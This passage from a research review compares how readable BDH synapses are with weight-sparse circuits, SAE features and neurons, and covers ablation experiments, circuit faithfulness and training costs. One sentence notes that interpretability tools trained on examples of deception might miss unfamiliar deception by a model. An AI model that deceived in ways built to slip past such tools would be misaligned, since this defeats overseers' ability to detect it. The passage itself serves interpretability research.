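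Software Wrighter Lab's *Small Models (4/6): This AI Has a Visible Brain* comes closer to the question. It describes a version of BDH trained on Shakespeare, with added tools for inspecting neurons, and labels one neuron as responding to emotional words and another to abstract nouns. It gives no statistics for these labels and doesn't test synapses. This version's developer also forces 80% of neurons to be inactive, while the original BDH became sparse without such a rule.

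The Polish model is available to download, so other researchers could try a small version of the test. They could search for a synapse that responds to the złoty and the euro, then test it on Polish sentences about banks, trade and prices. A success would be the first sign that concept synapses appear in a BDH model that Pathway didn't train. CodeSOTA considers the model undertrained, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

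## Does the model use the single connection?

A synapse that responded only to currencies might still have no effect on the model's predictions. Neither Kosowski and colleagues nor Pathway has reported removing or strengthening such a synapse to test this, and no one else appears to have tried.

### What removing one synapse would change

The equations show what such an experiment would involve. They are simplest in BDH-Normfree, a version without layer normalisation. Kosowski and colleagues use it for analysis, since models generally fail to train without any normalisation. In this version, the compressed memory is exactly ρ = Eσ, and each neuron has its own list of 256 numbers, one column of ρ.

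Suppose a synapse of strength s links neuron A's y activity to neuron C's x activity. Setting it to zero changes only C's list:

new list for C = old list for C − s × (column A of E)

In general, removing the synapse σ(i, j) subtracts σ(i, j) times column i of E from neuron j's list, and strengthening it adds a multiple of the same column.

As with any synapse, this matters only when C is active in x again, and only for neurons that are already active in x. The sum that reaches such a neuron k then changes by

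− s × (x activity of C) × (entry of D_y E from A to k)

In the earlier example with neurons A, B and C, A had only one synapse, so removing it would reduce B's y activity from 0.28 to zero. In the model with the currency synapse, A's temporary number adds up contributions from every neuron in the head that is active in x. If 5% of the head's 12,288 neurons are active and all contribute equally, removing one of the roughly 614 contributions lowers the total by 0.16%. An experimenter who removed only the currency synapse might therefore see almost no change, even if the model depended heavily on its memory of the topic.

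Larger interventions would help to interpret such a result.

| Intervention | What it would suggest if only predictions about currencies changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the currency synapse | The model relies on this particular pair |
| Remove all of neuron A's synapses | The model relies on what A writes to memory, whatever it is paired with |
| Remove every synapse that separates currency sentences from others | The model spreads the information over many pairs |
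| Remove everything the model wrote at the word "pound" | The whole pattern of changes carries the information |
| Strengthen the currency synapse in a text about something else | The synapse can influence predictions, though the model may not normally use it |

An experimenter could measure the effect in the translation task by removing the synapse after the model has read an English sentence about the pound, then checking whether "livre sterling" becomes less likely in the French translation. The experimenter should compare the result with the effect of removing other synapses of neuron C, chosen so that their removal changes C's list by the same amount.

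Rotary position encoding makes the removal itself harder. In the earlier example, C and its rotation partner D rotate by one radian per token. One token after an update of 0.4, A's synapse with C is 0.22 and its synapse with D is −0.34. If an experimenter then sets only the synapse with C to zero, the rotation brings it to −0.28 at the next token, further from zero than the −0.17 it would otherwise have reached. To avoid this, the experimenter can stop the model from writing A's activity into C's list.

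Trained models also normalise each list before writing it to memory and after reading from memory. If a removal shrinks everything the model reads by the same proportion, normalisation scales it back up. The test is worth running both normally and with the scaling factors frozen at their original values. The normal run measures the net effect on predictions, and the frozen run measures the synapse's direct contribution.

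### Different synapses, identical behaviour

A deeper difficulty is that BDH-GPU never reads σ, only the compressed version Eσ. In the earlier example, two tables of synapses gave the same stored number, 0.08. In the first table, C had synapses of 0.56 with A and 0.2 with B. In the second, it had a synapse of 0.16 with A and none with B. Removing A's synapse changes the stored number to −0.2 in the first table and to 0 in the second. Both tables describe the same model state, so the effect of removing the synapse depends on which table is used.

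For each neuron, E maps 49,152 synapses to a list of 256 numbers, so the synapses can change in at least 48,896 independent ways without affecting the list. Someone could give the currency synapse almost any value and cancel the effect by adjusting about 256 of C's other synapses. The model's current prediction and all later ones would stay the same, because it carries only the compressed memory forward.

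Only one of these tables matches the recorded activity, so the currency synapse is a true record of how often and how strongly its two neurons were active together. But it need not be a separate working part of the model. Similarly, a bank's ledger can list every deposit, but the bank pays out from the total. This conclusion follows from the equations and still needs testing on a trained model.

The removal experiment remains meaningful despite this ambiguity. With the recorded table, removing a synapse puts the memory in the state it would have been in if A's activity had never gone into C's list. The experiment would therefore show whether this route through the model has a causal effect, even though the model does not store the route's strength as a single number.

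### Do synapses become real parts in the graph version?

The graph version of BDH stores every synapse separately, so an experimenter could change the value of one synapse alone. Those who read single synapses as concepts can argue that BDH-GPU is just an efficient way to run that graph.

But more than one graph gives the same behaviour. Kosowski and colleagues prove that a graph model with far fewer synapses can reproduce the memory of BDH-Normfree exactly. Their construction picks any 2d neurons (512 when d is 256) and adds a step that redirects the model's writes so that they all go to those neurons, which makes all other synapses unnecessary. A model with 49,152 neurons would need about 25 million synapses per layer instead of 2.4 billion.

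Each synapse in the smaller graph is also a real variable, but its value is a weighted sum of many of the original synapses. Only about 1% of neurons are among the 512, so the two neurons joined by the currency synapse would probably have no synapse between them in the smaller graph. Two graph models can therefore produce the same text even though only one has a currency synapse. The argument from the graph version would be much stronger if someone trained that version directly and found a currency synapse there.

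### Could the compressed memory still keep synapses apart?

A second defence relies on sparsity. Compressed sensing can sometimes recover a long list of numbers from a much smaller set of sums, provided that nearly all the numbers are zero. As a rule of thumb, if k out of n numbers are nonzero and the sums use random factors, recovery takes about 2k ln(n/k) sums. By this rule, 256 sums are enough to recover about 16 nonzero synapses out of a possible 49,152, since 2 × 16 × ln(49,152/16) ≈ 257.

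BDH's activity isn't nearly sparse enough for this. Whenever C is active in x, it gains a synapse with every neuron that was active in y in the previous layer.

| Share of neurons active in y | C's nonzero synapses after one update | Sums needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,458 | 14,700 |
| 2.5% | 1,229 | 9,100 |
| 0.1% | 49 | 680 |
| 0.03% | 15 | 240 |

At the reported 5%, one update creates about 150 times too many synapses, and later updates add more. E is also a trained table, so the rule for random sums is only a rough guide to what E preserves.

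The defence could still work if most of these synapses are tiny and a dozen or so are much stronger, because one can often recover a few large values approximately. Kosowski and colleagues plot how many connections each neuron keeps after they remove weak synapses, but not how strength varies across a single neuron's synapses. Measuring that variation would be easy and would help settle whether the defence works.

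The model multiplies what it reads by D_y and applies the ReLU, without running a recovery algorithm. If the columns of E were random, each of C's other synapses would leak into the reading of the currency synapse at about 1/√256 = 1/16 of its own strength, with a random sign. With 16 other synapses as strong as the currency synapse, the combined noise would be a quarter of the signal. With 256 it would match the signal, and with 2,458 it would be about three times as large.

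Kosowski and colleagues show that the ReLU can remove much of this kind of noise when the model compresses its trained connections. This works well if each neuron has few connections, or if a message reaches a cluster of neurons that are closely connected to the receiver. In the second case, many weak signals add up to exceed the noise. If the compressed memory works similarly, it probably preserves which groups of neurons were active together better than which individual pairs were.

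### How Gao and colleagues tested their circuits

Trained weights in a weight-sparse Transformer don't have this ambiguity, because the model calculates with each one directly. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that forcing most weights to zero guarantees that a model has few interactions and no interference weights, but makes training very expensive. Researchers can set one of the remaining weights to zero and measure the effect, as they did in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*.

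Gao and colleagues ran two tests on whole circuits. They froze everything outside a circuit and found that the circuit was sufficient for the task, and they ablated only the circuit and found that it was necessary. The tests complement each other because a circuit could pass the first by doing the task in a way the full model never does, and a part could pass the second if the whole model relies on it for something unrelated to the task.

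Unlike setting a part to zero, freezing it at its average preserves any constant signal that other parts depend on. If a neuron's activity is always close to 5, setting it to zero disturbs the model far more than holding it at 5. The researchers also changed individual activities to check their descriptions of the circuits they studied by hand. They acknowledge that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it describes what the full model computes. They say full confidence would require a variant of causal scrubbing, in which an experimenter replaces a part's activity with its activity on other texts that the explanation treats as equivalent.

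### Drori's objection

Jacob Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* shows how a small, readable circuit can give the wrong explanation. Drori trained four two-layer Transformers on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three were sparse, with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, between one in 500 and one in 64 of their total. He then searched for circuits that choose the right pronoun for a name, identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, or predict whether a sentence should end in a question mark.

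The search even found a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori set the task of predicting "is" after a sentence opening that contained a male name and "when" after one that contained a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A circuit of about 30 parts was correct more than 95% of the time. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 parts for a similar error. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 parts is still very few for a task the model had no reason to learn.

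Some circuits also worked differently from the full model. In one case, an attention head focused on the person's name in the full model but attended equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit still worked because the values the head copied were close to zero except at names. In another case, a part separated questions from other sentences in the circuit but not in the full model, so the label "question detector" would have been correct only for the circuit.

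The clearest failure involved sentences with two names. The correct pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so two rules fit those sentences equally well.

| Sentence | Correct word | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Leo went to the shop, Mia urged … | him | him | him |
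| When Leo went to the shop, Alex urged … | him | him | her |

The full model was right on 89% of sentences where the two names differed in gender and 81% of those where they had the same gender, so it must have been matching the gender of the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits instead used the opposite of the second name's gender and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

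Layer normalisation may explain part of this. Suppose many parts of the full model together add 20 towards the right answer, and the rest of the activity has a size of 100. If the circuit keeps only one part, which adds 1, and the rest of the activity shrinks to 5, the proportion is the same. Normalisation then produces a similar result in both cases, so one minor part seems to account for the whole answer. When Drori froze the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Freezing made circuits from a larger model generalise better to same-gender sentences but made those from a smaller model generalise worse, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

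### How far the objection reaches

Drori limits his criticism to the search for circuits and says his results are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. He also set unwanted parts to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, he thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 parts. A commenter on the post was surprised by this, having generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. Drori's results are therefore a strong warning about the method, but they don't show that the circuits of Gao and colleagues are wrong.

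Gao and colleagues have better evidence for their bracket-counting circuit than a pruning test alone could provide. They used the circuit to predict errors on long lists, and the full, unpruned model made those errors. The errors also closely tracked the activity of the channel that the circuit uses to measure nesting depth. If the circuit had existed only after pruning, the prediction would probably have been wrong.

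A researcher who works on parameter decomposition reports similar problems in the discussion of Drori's post. They arise when a search removes important parts whose effects cancel out. The researcher suggests a remedy similar to the one in VPD, which is to remove random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, or the subset that an optimiser finds most damaging. A faithful circuit should keep working in both cases. The optimiser has to use the same subset for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on particular texts.

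Another method for finding circuits has a similar weakness. Drori expected graphs of learned features to be more faithful than his circuits but wanted someone to check. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known mechanism to examine transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. These transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers but hides the intermediate reasoning.

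Removing one synapse from BDH would avoid much of this trouble because almost all of the model would keep running as usual. The problem would recur if someone deleted all but a few synapses to show that those few were enough. BDH normalises what it reads from memory, so the remaining synapses could look far more powerful than they are in the full model.

### A single weight that can ruin a model

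A large effect doesn't prove that a part represents a concept either. Some dense language models contain a "super weight", one trained weight among billions whose removal ruins the output. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeats the removal test on five models, using locations from earlier work. It measures the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between. In OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In the smaller OLMo-1B, it rose 3,663-fold, and the model's score on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell to 27%, close to random guessing.

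OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the same questions correctly, down from 73.3%. It only had to rank four answers, which a model can do fairly well even when it can no longer write sensible text. An ablation's apparent effect can therefore depend on the chosen measure. Removing the currency synapse might change the probability of "livre sterling" even if it didn't change a score on translation questions.

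Super weights depend on unusually large activations that differ between model families, and they aren't simply the largest weights. When the researchers picked weights by size in five other models, removing them had no measurable effect.

Removing a super weight damages predictions about everything, including currencies, so no one would call it a "currency weight". It therefore fails the test that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set for a readable weight. Drori noticed something similar in his sparse models, where the parts whose removal did the most damage were often missing from his circuits and had activity he couldn't interpret. He suspects that they act as a kind of constant background signal that keeps the rest of the model working normally.

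### Steering with learned features

Researchers have run far more causal tests on SAE features than on synapses. In a steering test, they add a feature's direction to a model's activity and check whether the output moves towards that feature's concept. The equivalent in BDH would be to strengthen a synapse.

Results for SAEs were still in dispute in 2026. The benchmark AxBench concluded that even simple methods steer language models better than SAEs do, but a later paper argued that SAEs can outperform those methods. The adviser of two AxBench researchers responded in June with *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a rap with one verse against SAEs and another against causal interpretability. The earlier comparison of ways to change a Llama model's language also supports AxBench's conclusion but doesn't settle the question.

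*I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more basic problem, which is that a feature can closely match the right direction and still fail a test of its effect. The experimenter reproduced the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, where the true features are known, and trained two kinds of SAE on it from three random starts for each configuration. Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if its direction closely matches a true one, but when the experimenter removed or strengthened the recovered features, about 77% were causally inert. The experimenter cautions that this result is not direct evidence about SAEs on large models.

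Even if strengthening the currency synapse successfully steered BDH, that wouldn't prove that BDH normally uses the synapse. The test would also need a simple baseline, such as adding the average difference between BDH's memory after currency sentences and after other sentences. If the baseline changed BDH's predictions just as precisely, there would be little reason to think the single synapse had a special role.

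## How much of each model can be read, and what it costs

Kosowski and colleagues describe two synapses in a model with 19.3 billion. Even if both were selective and the model relied on them, two examples couldn't show whether readable synapses are common. Researchers have examined larger samples of the other units, but they used different tests, so the table below is not a ranking.

| Unit | How many exist | How many have been read, and by what test | Largest model tried | Must someone train a special model? |
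|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDH synapse | 19.3 billion in the model studied | two described, one of them tested on 100 sentences | about 38 million trained weights | yes |
| Nonzero trained weight in a weight-sparse Transformer | up to tens of millions | 10–15% of a sample, by removing each weight and checking a rule on new text; three circuits by hand | tens of millions of nonzero weights | yes |
| Neuron in an ordinary Transformer | about 1.6 million in Qwen3-32B | roughly 90% have one main role (counting positive and negative activity separately), by a preliminary audit | 35 billion trained weights | no |
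| SAE or transcoder feature | as many as the researcher chooses, tens of millions in the largest cases | samples, by using a written description to predict when the feature is active | commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku | no, but a second network |
| Learned part of the weights (VPD) | 9,972 in use | samples, by finding the passage that doesn't activate the part; a few pairs by hand | 67 million trained weights | no, but someone must learn the parts |

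Even when a high share of a model's units are readable, they may not explain much of what the model does. A label can fit a neuron's strongest activity and miss weak activity that adds up to something important. VPD measures this more directly. Its selected parts alone predict text about as well as the model did after 12% of its training. Nobody has published a comparable figure for BDH's synapses.

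### Why nobody can read the synapses one by one

At one second per synapse, reading all 19.3 billion would take more than 600 years. Larger models have even more synapses per trained weight, because doubling the number of neurons doubles the trained weights but quadruples the synapses. The model in the synapse study has 512 synapses for each trained weight. The largest BDH model in the paper, with 800 million trained weights and about a million neurons, has nearly 11,000 for each. The full table for one of its layers would take 4.4 terabytes, and its values would change with every byte of text.

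Ignoring inactive synapses would not shorten the list much. If 5% of neurons on each side were independently active at each byte, the average synapse would change about five times in 2,048 bytes. Real activity is less even, so some synapses must change much less often, but Kosowski and colleagues don't report how many.

Kosowski and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a chosen concept. Without one, a program needs another way to decide which synapses deserve attention. One possible procedure would be:

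1. Run the model on a large and varied collection of text and record when each neuron is active.
2. Keep the pairs that are active together more often than chance predicts.
3. Group synapses that rise and fall together, since a single mention of the pound changes hundreds of thousands of them.
4. For each group, have a language model compare passages in which both neurons are active with passages in which only one is, and describe the difference.
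5. Test the description on new text, then remove the synapses and check the effect on predictions.

The second step needs a strict threshold. Two unrelated neurons that are each active 5% of the time would both be active on about 2,500 bytes in a million. Among 19.3 billion such pairs, the highest count would be about 2,830 by chance alone. The threshold would have to be higher than that, because neighbouring bytes are not independent.

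Describing the neurons first would take less work. The activities of a synapse's two neurons determine its whole history, so fewer than 800,000 descriptions, one for each neuron's x and y activity in each layer, would cover every pair. A researcher could use them to predict which pairs should be selective and test only those. This would work best if BDH's neurons were already readable, but then reading the synapses would add less.

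### What BDH costs in performance

Kosowski and colleagues compared BDH-GPU with a GPT-2-style Transformer at sizes from 25 million to 800 million trained weights. The models learned to continue and translate parliamentary debates in English, Polish and Czech. Each processed 1.2 billion bytes, about three passes through the text. The Transformer could use up to 4,096 stored positions. The researchers tuned one of its training settings separately at each size, but for BDH-GPU they changed only the number of neurons.

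The BDH paper tests two versions of the model. The plain version follows the published code, while the other adds gates, which are learned controls on how much information passes through, and combines the predictions of all layers. The gated version matched the Transformer at every size. The paper claims only that the plain version "generally compares favorably", and it plots the errors without listing the numbers. The model used to study synapses was probably the plain version, so the best evidence on performance and the evidence on readability may come from different models.

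The comparison matches the models' number of trained weights, but not their computation. All of BDH's layers share the same weights, so an eight-layer model uses each weight eight times per token. At 800 million weights, BDH performs about 6.4 billion multiplications per token, compared with roughly 0.8 billion in the Transformer, excluding attention in both. A program that skipped inactive neurons could avoid much of this work. BDH's memory is also larger at this size, with about 2.1 billion numbers compared with 350 million, though unlike the Transformer's, it does not grow with the length of the text.

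At 380 million bytes, the training text was also small for the largest models, with less than half a byte for each trained weight in the 800-million-parameter model. The experiment therefore mostly tests how well the two designs learn from scarce data, which Kosowski and colleagues consider one of BDH's strengths. Within these limits, BDH seems to lose little or no predictive ability.

### What sparse weights cost

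Weight sparsity takes far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but takes even more computation to train. The researchers have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

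Sparse models are inefficient partly because of hardware. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for such blocks do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Training also takes extra computation because the algorithm keeps adjusting the weights it has set to zero. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

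Training on more text doesn't solve the problem either. It improved predictions, but the circuits generally grew. The three circuits read by hand were also among the simplest. In the circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other work.

Because of these drawbacks, the researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones, with a bridge between the two models before each attention and MLP step. During training, they run hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalise differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's. This pushes the sparse model to perform similar computations at similar points. So far they have changed a dense model's behaviour through only two channels, which they picked by hand in four-layer models.

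Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on text that matters for safety, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would take less compute than explaining everything a large model does, but it could miss deception that is unlike the training examples.

### What sparse autoencoders cost and leave out

An SAE leaves the original model unchanged but requires training a second network. Joseph Bloom's SAE for one point in GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, each with 768 weights for reading and 768 for writing. That makes about 38 million weights, nearly a third as many as GPT-2 small has. SAEs of this size for all 12 layers would together have more than three times as many weights as the model.

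Training an SAE also takes a lot of recorded activity. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion lists of neuron activity for a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Researchers then have to label the features, and if they want to see which features reappear across several SAEs, they have to repeat the training for each one.

The ordinary SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested left about 15% of the variation in activity unexplained. This gap could matter because SAEs tend to miss rare features, and a concept important for safety could easily be rare.

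Explanations of whole computations have larger gaps. In the better of the two transcoder versions that Shi and colleagues compared, 39% of the influence on the output passed through activity that the features did not reproduce. Gao and colleagues note that such graphs don't fully explain why attention focuses on particular tokens. They also say that some earlier circuits built from SAE features needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain one behaviour, too many for a person to follow.

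### Larger and newer BDH models

Among the newer BDH models, BDH-CQ has the most detailed results. It has 150 million trained weights. Engdahl and colleagues tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. With two attempts allowed, it solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, or 29.5%, at a computed cost of $0.0007 each.

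Pathway (2026) puts BDH-CQ's cost at about an eleventh of that of GPT 5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scored 34.2%. The comparison somewhat favours BDH-CQ, because its figure covers only rented hardware, while Luna's is based on the price OpenAI charges customers. BDH-CQ also trained specifically on this kind of puzzle. The result is still strong for such a small model.

BDH-CQ's mistakes would be a good subject for synapse reading. In one experiment, a marker in the corner of the grid showed which of two demonstrated rules to apply. The model solved 68 of 120 such puzzles. When the marker varied but the rule stayed the same, it solved all 40. Engdahl and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from a wrong grid whether the model learned too narrow a rule or applied the right one incompletely. The published tests examine only the answers, but if the model's memory were readable,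 researchers could check what it had stored after the demonstrations and before it began its answer.

Engdahl and colleagues also mention early experiments on models with 1 billion to 600 billion trained weights, in which prediction error fell as size increased, much as it does in Transformers. They give no error figures and don't describe any synapses. Pathway's *The Post-Transformer era starts here* lists a 97.4% solve rate on Sudoku Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles, which is another measure of performance. CodeSOTA reports no synapse reading for the outside model trained on Polish. As of early December 2026, the 38-million-weight model from 2025 appears to be the largest BDH model with a published synapse reading.

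### The comparison nobody has run

A fair comparison would require training a BDH model, a dense Transformer and a weight-sparse Transformer on the same text to about the same prediction error. The dense model would supply the neurons, SAE features and learned parts of the weights. Reaching the same error would take very different amounts of computation for the three models, which the researchers should report alongside the results. At the size of the original synapse model, even the sparse Transformer might be practical to train.

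The researchers would also have to fix a list of concepts in advance. It should include some that can be recognized by spelling, such as "euro", and others that depend on meaning, such as the pound as money. Each concept needs contrast sentences about closely related subjects. For every concept and every type of unit, a program would choose the best unit on one set of sentences and test it on another. The separate test set is essential because BDH has so many candidate units. On 100 sentences, the best of 20,000 unrelated neurons would separate concept sentences from contrast sentences in a little over 70% of pairs by luck alone, and the best of 151 million synapses would do so in just over 80%.

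Every selected unit should then go through the same removal test, with a randomly chosen unit of similar strength as a control. If synapses were as selective as the other units but removing them had much less effect, they would be useful indicators of what has appeared in the model's input but poor explanations of how it makes predictions.

This search would show how many concepts have a readable unit. To estimate how many units are readable, researchers need to draw units at random and try to describe each one. If none of 500 random synapses passed, the true share of readable synapses would probably be below 0.6%, but 0.6% of 19.3 billion is about 116 million. Readable synapses could therefore be rare and still numerous enough to cover every concept on the list.

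Researchers have made parts of this comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues tested learned parts of the weights against transcoder features in the same model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used one procedure on both sparse and dense models, but they tested only trained weights. Researchers could adapt that procedure to synapses. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test on BDH or a comparison of all five units.
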